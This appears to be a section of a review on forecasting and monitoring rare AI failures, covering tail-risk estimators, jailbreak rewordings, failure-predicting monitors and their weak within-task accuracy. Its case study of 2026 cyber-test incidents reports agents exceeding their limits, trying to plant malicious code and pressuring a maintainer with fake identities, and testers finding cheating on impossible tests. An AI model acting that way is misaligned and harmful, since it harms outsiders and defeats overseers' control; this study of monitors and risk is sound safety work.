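In the password game, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of nearly 60 to less than 2. However, the highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, and an accurate forecast of such a small risk is of little use. On the grid, forecastability training was no better than ordinary training until the researchers added calibration.

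A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, is a better test of whether forecasts can improve without the risk disappearing. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 sets of prompts that the researchers had kept out of training. On the toxic prompts, this means the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by a factor of only about 1.8.

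Forecastability training needs examples of the rare inputs. The final test used new passwords but kinds of attack the model had already seen. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to fail predictably in ways its developers have already found, but the problem of forecasting unknown failure modes remains. Schwarzer and Niekum also drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. The untrained model's typical forecast error then rose from a factor of nearly 60 to more than 5,000. Training with the same mismatch corrected most of this, but it required samples of the deployment prompts.

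A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of the response, so the model might have learned to leak the password later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer responses from a larger model, which leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

### Measuring one query's failure probability

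All these forecasts start from the failure probabilities of the riskiest test queries. Estimating a probability of 1 in a million with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 million responses to the same query. Calculating the probability of one fixed answer takes much less computation, but it leaves out the many other wordings in which a model can reveal the same information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get round this with a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful responses much more often. They sample responses from the variant and correct for the difference between the two models, a technique that statisticians call *importance sampling*:

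p = average over the variant's responses of (original's probability of the response ÷ variant's probability of the response) × F

F is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the variant gives 500 responses, of which 250 are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those 250. The estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer had sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

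On five small open models, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It needs access to the model's internal workings, an automated judge that can recognise harm, and a variant that fails in much the same ways as the original. If the variant rarely produces the original's typical failures, a few responses with enormous weights determine the result, and the estimate is far too low when the sample misses them. Angell and colleagues tested single responses from models that do not reason at length before answering, so they have not shown that the method works for agents.

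Their measurements also bear on how much can be predicted from context. They gave each model 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response complied with 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 attempts at each request, the model complied at least once with 74% of them. The researchers then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about 1 in a million to 19%.

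Comparing with the worst of 25 rewordings overstates the effect of a typical rewording, and the smallest estimates are very uncertain. Even so, the results are a problem for the view that dangerous contexts are recognisable. Risk differs enormously between contexts, as that view holds, but two requests that mean the same thing to a human reader can be at opposite ends of the range.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found good agreement. This was an easy test because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both.

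### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe variant in another way, called *logit path extrapolation*. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, or logit. They blend the two models' logits using a weight α, which runs from 0 (only the variant) to 1 (only the original). They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, then extrapolate to α = 1.

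They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, once the rate is below 50%. Suppose the blend complies 40% of the time at α = 0.5, 13% at 0.55 and 4% at 0.6. Each step of 0.05 divides the rate by about 3.2, so after eight more steps, at α = 1, the original model's rate would be about 4 in a million. A few hundred responses are enough to estimate the first three rates. The result is sensitive to the slope. If the line were 10% steeper beyond α = 0.6, the estimate would be 1.6 in a million.

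Pernice and Aranguri took standard harmful requests that the model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. They asked which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method ranked the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and it beat importance sampling.

The researchers scored this ranking of requests by AUROC. A high score shows that the method can separate risky prompts from safe ones, but not that its estimated rates are right or that anyone can predict which response to a given prompt will be harmful. The evidence comes from one small model and one variant, and the researchers warn that the straight-line relation may not hold elsewhere.

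Schwarzer and Niekum separately object that methods that make failures common in order to count them may be dangerous even in a test, because they cause many severe failures. This matters much more for an agent with real tools than for text that nobody acts on. Extrapolating from queries that have not yet produced a failure avoids the danger, but it requires trusting that the fitted line holds beyond the observed data.

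### Whether a forecast should err on the high side

Other estimators have biases too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several on very small language models, using each to estimate the probability of a particular next token, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that would produce the token often found none and estimated the probability as zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

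Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of 1 in a million is about as likely as 20 coin tosses all landing heads, and each toss is easy to study. The method fits a distribution to the model's internal activity, and its accuracy depends on how well that distribution describes the activity. It was less biased than the strongest alternative, and it was more accurate in two of three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimates could score better. Dorman and colleagues propose another framework for sampling and estimating rare outputs.

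Parulekar and Liu conclude that auditors of catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer an estimator that errs on the high side. Schwarzer and Niekum disagree, because the size of the overestimate depends on the shape of the tail and how far the forecast extends, so nobody knows how much protection it gives. They prefer an accurate forecast with an explicit safety margin. Their argument seems stronger for extrapolation to deployment, where a missing failure mode can easily outweigh the upward bias.

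### A risk level for the whole deployment

A developer can use a good tail forecast to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, or how many people should have access to it. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using the riskiest queries seen so far to estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk becomes too high. Using recent queries would also reduce the problem of test queries that no longer resemble real ones.

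In the worked example, the forecast gives the worst of 100,000 queries a failure rate of about 1.7%, but it does not identify that query or predict when it will arrive. Loss limits that ignored current volatility had the same weakness in McNeil and Frey's backtests.

An attacker may also find the worst query before the developer does. The forecasts of aggregate risk assume that the model answers each query once, but an attacker who sent that query 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

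Importance sampling and logit path extrapolation estimate the risk of a particular prompt, so a developer could use them to find and fix dangerous prompts before release. But both methods require hundreds of sampled responses for each prompt, and the estimate may no longer hold after a small change in wording.

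## Whether a monitor can tell which run will fail, and in time

Even an exact estimate of a prompt's risk doesn't show which of its runs will fail. An agent's run gives a monitor more information than a single response, because it can last for dozens of steps and each step adds to the context. If failing runs begin to look different from successful ones early enough, a monitor could stop them before they do harm. Most of the evidence comes from agents that leave a bug unfixed or give a wrong answer, not from catastrophes.

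### Hard tasks and failing runs

The two programming problems in the opening section, both bugs in the website toolkit Django, illustrate the main difficulty. A predictor that went only by each problem's failure rate scored 0.900 over all the runs but 0.500 within either problem. Esfandiaridoulabi and colleagues generalise this by splitting the *pooled* AUROC, which covers runs of many tasks together, into two parts:

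pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs, each made up of a failed and a successful run, in which both runs are by the same model on the same task. The cross-task part covers all other pairs. In the Django example, w is 0.18 because 18 of the 100 pairs come from a single problem. It shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For one model's ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, w was about 0.0007. At that value, if a monitor improved from guessing to perfect prediction within every task, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

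The study used about 164,000 recorded runs of agents attempting the same tasks repeatedly. Most of the tasks were software repairs, though one collection, with 17 models, covers ten kinds of work. In more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs compared, the two runs involved different tasks or different models.

The pooled AUROCs reported for published monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. A "difficulty oracle" can match this without reading the runs it scores. It gives each run the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task, and its AUROC was 0.945 on 80,036 runs by three Llama models and 0.974 on 67,074 runs by a newer model, Qwen3-Coder. A monitor can therefore score above 0.9 by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

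The researchers then trained predictors on what the agent had done so far, including its choice of tools, its error messages and how often it repeated itself. For the Llama models the results were:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None (difficulty oracle) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

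Among 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the loss of short runs from the later rows doesn't explain the improvement. The within-task score didn't improve with Qwen3-Coder. It stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.

Monitors built by other teams did no better early on. Automata had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete runs, but a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after the first turn. EarlyEval reached an AUROC of 0.72 before the agent had taken any steps, which shows how well the task alone predicts failure. Within tasks, it scored between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps.

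Probes of two models' internal states didn't help either, with average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. The same internal states could be used to identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on. For one model, the data ruled out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal. Predictors that use only the prompt, like those described earlier, cannot do better than 0.5 on this measure because they give every run of a prompt the same score.

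Failures were also harder to predict in stronger models. In the collection with 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so this is only a correlation. If it holds, monitors will be worst at predicting failures in the models that can do the most damage.

These within-task scores cover only the tasks where a model's recorded attempts included both successes and failures, between 22% and 41% of the total. In the 17-model collection, about 70% of the variation in outcomes was between combinations of task and model, and about 30% was between runs of the same task by the same model.

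For rare failures, the variation in outcomes would divide very differently. In the earlier worked example, knowing whether a context is risky accounts for only about 1% of that variation, despite the near-perfect AUROC. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about which run in a risky context will fail, which is what these monitors predict worst.

### When stopping a run early pays

A developer can act on a task's difficulty before the run begins. Esfandiaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that had an AUROC of 0.841 on new coding tasks before any agent attempted them, and 0.786 when it used only the text of the problem.

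Esfandiaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to measure how much each kind of information helps. With two million tokens, an agent that worked through 500 tasks in order solved 53. Ranking the tasks by token use and by another model's success rate raised this to about 167. A policy that used the agent's true success rates solved 173.

Stopping runs that looked bad after five turns was much less useful. On another model's runs, it solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well did, and no more than taking them in turn. In simulations of monitors with different accuracy, stopping early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. Real monitors had reached only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. In the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of two to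 ten million tokens, but did with 25 million.

These thresholds apply when the goal is to save money. In this experiment, a missed failure wastes some tokens, while a false alarm can throw away a solved task. If a missed failure could do severe damage, a much weaker monitor might be worth acting on. But at 0.50 to 0.55, this monitor is barely better than a coin toss, however high the stakes.

Some evidence suggests that waiting longer helps. The study cites FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts coding runs that seem to be failing. It cut token use by 15% to 20% when set to interrupt 5% of successful runs. Its training includes pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, so it has to learn more than how hard each task is. It also raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that the signal appears late.

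### Whether errors grow more random

Runs of the same task may be hard to tell apart because the agent's errors really are random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and high for one whose answer keeps changing.

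The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Since models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were clearly more random, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

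On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of future systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If they are right, outcomes will be harder to predict from what an observer knows before a run as agents take on longer tasks. But the measure counts rare failures as almost entirely random, whatever their cause. Suppose an agent fails a task with probability p. In the squared-error version of the measure, which the researchers use for software repairs, the total error is p, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is then 1 − p, so a failure that happens once in a hundred runs counts as 99% random. Perhaps the agent fails whenever it meets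 a certain error message, and the message appears in one run in a hundred. Nobody could tell beforehand which run would fail, but a monitor that saw the message would catch every failure. Randomness between runs limits prediction before a run much more than it limits what a monitor can detect during one.

### Confidence before the last step

Agents can report how confident they are, which might give a monitor an early sign of trouble. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The models searched the web for answers to hard questions from three benchmarks. They tried each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The study also recorded four measures of how uncertain each model was about its next words.

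At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the measures exceeded 0.60, and even after 90% of the steps none reached 0.70. Combining the measures did not improve the early predictions. The models were overconfident: at the halfway point, their average confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to path switching. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 65% to 70%. It then tried the Nobel Prize clue, and then combined the clues before it found the right man. Its early confidence was about searches it later abandoned. On the benchmark this question comes from, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average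 was 8.5 per run.

Hard questions might cause both more switching and worse predictions, so the researchers sorted one model's runs on that benchmark by how often it had solved the question:

| Questions | Successes in eight attempts | AUROC just before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 0 to 2 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 3 to 5 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| Easy | 6 to 8 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

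The middle row is the most informative, because the medium questions were all about equally hard for the model. A score that depended only on the question could reach at most about 0.63 in that group, so most of the 0.821 must come from differences between runs. This is some of the best evidence that a monitor can tell apart runs of the same task. But the monitor can't do so early, and during a run nobody knows which switch will be the last.

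In *Last Step Matters*, the models with low early scores were mostly rating how likely the next search was to return something useful, not how likely the final answer was to be correct. But the pattern was the same when the researchers asked one model, after every step, how likely a correct final answer was. *Last Step Matters* also measured progress as a share of the finished run, which Esfandiaridoulabi and colleagues found inflates scores. Automata, for example, scored 0.630 a quarter of the way through and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that showed it about as much of the run. The halfway scores in *Last Step Matters* were low despite this advantage.

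Confidence was more informative in the middle of coding tasks. On 89 command-line tasks, three models' confidence halfway through a run predicted failure with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that has changed files can't switch direction as freely as one that has only read web pages, and agents did switch less often on these tasks. But they pooled runs from different tasks, and a model may be less confident about harder tasks from the start. That is probably part of the explanation, because early scores in the larger study were near random within individual coding tasks.

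The researchers also had a second model, GLM-5.1, monitor one agent's web searches for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. The monitor's AUROC was 0.622 after a tenth of the run and 0.680 halfway through, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence at the halfway point. However, hard questions lead to failed searches in almost every attempt, and the agent's success rate ranged from 5% on the hard questions to 91% on the easy ones. Difficulty could explain the monitor's whole advantage, and the study reports no AUROC for runs on the same question to rule this out.

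Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps. The advice is sensible when nobody has used the wrong answer yet, but it does not help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

### Alarms measured against the start of a failure

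How early an alarm is depends on what one measures it against. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, use the *onset*, the exact token at which the failure begins. Their protocol, PREWARN, requires failed responses with a marked onset, and has three steps:

1. Set the monitor's alarm threshold on one set of responses, so that no more than a chosen share of the healthy ones, such as 5%, set it off.
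2. Run the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold.
3. Record whether the first alarm in each failed response comes before or after the onset, and by how many tokens.

They tried it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, here 4,096 tokens. Three small open models each wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels in the test data.

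AUROC is the wrong measure of early warning, as loops show. Every loop runs to the length limit and few healthy responses do, so a rule that raises an alarm only at the limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for all three models. The rule never gave early warning, because by the limit the loop had already filled the rest of the response.

The main monitors were linear probes that read the model's internal state after each token. The researchers trained them to raise the alarm from 256 tokens before the onset. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the simplest version gave these results:

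| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loops in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| First alarm before the loop | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The probe's AUROC is almost perfect on every model, but its timing varies. In two of the models it usually raises the alarm before a loop starts, and in the third it usually does so only afterward. A warning of 172 tokens, or roughly 130 words, is ample for a program that halts the model automatically but far too short for a human reviewer. Simple rules that measure repetition or the model's certainty warned little more often than random alarms, and some warned less often, because both signs appear mainly once the loop has started.

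A more elaborate probe, which adjusts a copy of the model's layers, raised the share of early alarms to 72% for Apertus and 39% for Mistral. Mistral may show few signs of a loop before the loop begins, in which case no monitor could do much better.

Some prompts probably cause more loops than others, and De Negri and colleagues don't compare responses to the same prompt, so the probe's warnings may partly reflect the prompt. But on Apertus and Llama, the simple probe flagged tokens about three times as often in the last 256 tokens before a loop as it did earlier in the response. The prompt is the same throughout a response, so it can't explain the increase. The length of the response might, because most loops on these two models began after a healthy response would have ended. On prompts from sources that the researchers had kept out of training, the probe's first alarm came before the loop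 in only 20% of cases for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

Few catastrophic failures have such a clear beginning. If an agent breaks into a computer system, the onset could be the first unauthorised command, the plan that led to it or the moment when the agent misread its instructions. An alarm between the plan and the command would be late if the plan is the onset, but early if the command is. The command is the better choice for preventing harm, because nothing has happened outside the model until then.

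### Studies with earlier warnings

Several other studies report that monitors can warn of failure well before the end of a run. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, scored agents that handle requests from simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Their method gives each step of a conversation four risk scores:

- how improbable the model found the content words it or the customer produced
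- how closely the agent is repeating an earlier message
- how poorly the result of a tool matches the agent's request
- how poorly the customer's reply matches the agent's last message

The risk of that step is the largest of the four values after weighting. The score for the whole run combines the average risk of its riskiest steps with the risk of the single riskiest step, on the theory that one bad episode can ruin a conversation. Across three models and three kinds of customer, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 and was higher than that of every alternative tested.

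All these figures pool different tasks. Esfandiaridoulabi and colleagues analysed other runs of the same benchmark and found that a model's failure rate on its other attempts at a task predicted failure with a median AUROC of 0.855. TRACER has the advantage of needing no earlier attempts. But since task difficulty alone can produce a higher score than TRACER's, these results don't show that TRACER detects anything about the individual run.

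With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER raised an alarm within the first fifth of the run in 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks. Tayebati and colleagues do not report how many successful runs also set off the alarm. That figure matters because an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would catch every failure. Their other results suggest that false alarms were common. In retail, the AUROC for complete runs was 0.673. If the alarm ranks runs in the same order as the overall score, any threshold that catches 97% of failures must also flag at least 31% of successes.

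Robots allow a stricter test of timing, because a simulator can return to an earlier moment and try again. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The model attempted ten household tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove, from 50 starting positions each. For failed runs in the test set, the researchers restored saved moments and let the model continue four times from each. They defined the *point of no return* as the first saved moment from which all four continuations failed, provided that all continuations from later saved moments failed too.

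Before that point, their predictor had an AUROC of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.79. It reads the model's internal state and estimates the chance of failure. The choice of alarm threshold made a large difference:

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median lead of timely alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
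| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Runs could last up to 520 steps, so even the shortest of these leads would leave time to intervene. Measuring against the point of no return is better than measuring against the end of the run, because a robot may fail long before the run ends. The estimate is still rough, because the AUROC comes from only 25 failures and four continuations cannot reliably distinguish a hopeless position from one with a 20% chance of recovery.

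The success rate ranged from 12% on the hardest task to 80% on the easiest, so we can check how much of the predictor's score task difficulty could explain. Over all 500 runs, a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 that Rogers and colleagues report before the point of no return. The comparison isn't exact because the two figures cover different sets of runs. But the model's input includes the instructions in words and a view of the objects, so its internal state very likely reveals the task, and their predictor may have learned little more than which tasks are hard.

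Difficulty is much less likely to explain the results that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentForesight*. They trained a small language model to read a run one step at a time and raise an alarm at the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction could still have led to success. Their data contain 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs by teams of agents working on mathematics, coding and open-ended research.

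To make most of the failures, the researchers took a successful run, inserted an error at a chosen step, let the agents carry on from there, and kept the new run if it failed. The original and the altered run share the same task and early steps, so a monitor that measured only task difficulty would give both the same score.

The trained monitor identified the exact decisive step in 59.5% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, identified that step in 54.0% of failures but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful runs. On an F1 score from 0 to 100, which combines exact hits and wrong alarms, the trained monitor scored 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.6.

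The inserted errors also make the result less convincing because they come from a short list of types, such as a slip in a calculation or a skipped check, and a monitor may learn to spot an error that doesn't fit its surroundings. The monitor scored 78.9 on coding, where all the failures were artificial, and 77.4 on mathematics, where most were. It scored 48.7 on open-ended research, where most failures arose naturally. On a separate set of failed runs from different systems, it did better than other models, finding the decisive step in 57.7% of cases. That set contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm.

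*AgentForesight* reports the strongest of these results on whether a monitor can tell one run from another, but its monitor raises the alarm only after the agent has taken the decisive step. That is early enough for a faulty calculation, which the agents can correct before they hand in an answer. But if the decisive step deletes a database or sends a dangerous file, the harm is already done. More of the same training would not make the alarm come sooner, because Zhang and colleagues trained the monitor on pairs of partial runs, one ending just before the error and one just after, and the correct response to the first was to let the run continue.

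## Whether patterns from past failures hold for new ones

A monitor trained on recorded failures is useful only if later failures arise in similar contexts. The recorded failures can't show whether they will, because an investigator who knows how a run ended can nearly always find something in its context that seems to explain it. Similarly, a market crash looks ordinary if volatility is measured at the end of the trading day, when the measurement includes the crash itself. A series of incidents in cybersecurity tests in 2026 is a good case to study because the organisations involved published much of what they knew beforehand and later replayed the incidents with a different context.

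### The cyber-test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, the agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

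Most of these 19 failures belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they were not independent. The runs also affected one another. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent published its own account credentials so that other agents taking the same test could use them. AISI found that later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so a failure in one run became part of the context of later runs.

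Anthropic searched 481 million of its own transcripts, including tests, training tasks and logs, for similar incidents. An automated filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models got into outsiders' real systems, and nothing else as severe. All four happened in tests built by one partner company. The test prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

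The two sets of incidents had much in common:

| Condition | AISI's ten runs | Anthropic's seven runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Break into a simulated target | Break into a simulated target |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Developers' safety filters | Off | Off |
| Intended solution | Hard, and some faulty prompts led agents to conclude that there was none | Hard, and in two incidents the target had gone offline |
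| Limits in the prompt | No instruction against using the internet or deceiving people | No list of the systems in scope |

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much this context raises the risk. Anthropic found seven failing runs in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. An earlier, narrower search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. It found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. The failure rate in these tests was therefore about 3,000 times as high, but nearly all of them still passed without such an incident. The narrower search also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

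Incidents will usually share some conditions by chance. Suppose a developer records 20 yes-or-no features of every test, each present in half the tests and none related to misconduct. The probability that four incidents all match on a given feature is 1/8, so on average they will match on two or three of the 20. Chance probably doesn't explain the open internet connection, because the models could not have reached outsiders without it. Chance is harder to rule out for the other shared conditions, which are also common in cybersecurity tests that go well.

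In AISI's case, the open internet and the missing filters were the same in all 122 runs, so they cannot explain which runs failed. The choice of model explains much more. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs by Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 by the other five models. A monitor that ranked runs only by their model's rate would have had an AUROC of about 0.82, but nobody could have built it before the test, because the rates come from the test itself.

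### What people knew beforehand

AISI had deliberately chosen to use an open internet connection and no filters, to measure what the models could do at their most capable. AISI writes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

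There were warnings about how agents behave when a task is too hard. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to complete a test by going outside its rules. CyberScoop describes one case from this research in which AISI accidentally set a model an impossible test and the model kept trying to cheat. Anthropic's survey of agents' misconduct from the summer of 2026 cites an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

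Evaluators were also looking for a related danger, that agents could break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which evaluators run them. AISI had published a benchmark for this in March. In July, the agents reached the internet through a connection that AISI had given them, without breaking out.

Anthropic did not know that its partner's tests were connected to the internet. Its earliest incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, so a monitor trained in July on every failure then known to Anthropic would have had no example of it. Anthropic also says that it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules.

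The choice of model did not look like a warning either, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. People at AISI therefore knew the most important conditions in advance, except for the faulty prompts and how Mythos 5 would behave. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had judged the combination too dangerous to run.

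### Replaying the incidents with a different context

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the context had mattered in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because a model can take in only so much text. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They inserted up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation without internet access.

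Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run, including all 25 with the full set of clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. That instruction had a very large effect, but an observer would probably have watched a different part of the context. A monitor built on the assumption that agents stop when they learn that a target is real would have given the 25 runs with only the clarifications a low risk score.

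Asking the model predicted its behavior no better. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. Six of the seven models in this comparison often did the same. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack.

Anthropic replayed its own incidents and found that different models responded to different information. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real made it acknowledge that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

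A business record confirming that the target was a real company made no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already accepted this. But a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Knowing that signs of missing permission matter to Opus 4.7 helps predict that model's behavior, but it doesn't show how Mythos 5 responds to signs that a target is real.

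A warning also had less effect the further it was from the decision. When a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before the decision, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when the reminder came one turn earlier, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. A monitor that recorded only whether the context contained a reminder would treat these cases as identical.

Some of the same experiments suggest a remedy. In one incident, an internal research model searched the open internet for its target machine, which had shut down. When Anthropic replayed this with an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. But all these replays start partway through a run, when the agent already has a plan and a record of pursuing it, so they are weaker evidence of how misconduct starts than of what stops it.

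### How much data a safe context needs

Replays work well for conduct that recurs in half of all attempts, but showing that a context is safe takes far more replays. To be 95% confident that a context fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure, by the rule of thumb for zero events. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and 3 million runs of 10 hours would take about 3,400 years of computing.

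Those 3 million trials cover only one context. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether internet access is open and whether the filters are on, define 2^20, or 1,048,576, contexts. Testing all of them to the same standard would take about 3 trillion trials, or more than three years of ChatGPT messages at the mid-2025 rate. Real use would also be spread unevenly across contexts. At that rate, a context that came up once in a billion messages would receive two or three messages a day and take over 3,000 years to reach 3 million.

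Finer descriptions of context therefore make each estimate less precise. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts were spread evenly over the roughly one million contexts, each context would have about 460. If none of the transcripts in one context failed, that would show only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 150. Pooling all the transcripts into one broad context, including the seven failing runs, could rule out an average failure rate above about 1 in 37 million, but the rate in some narrower contexts could still be higher.

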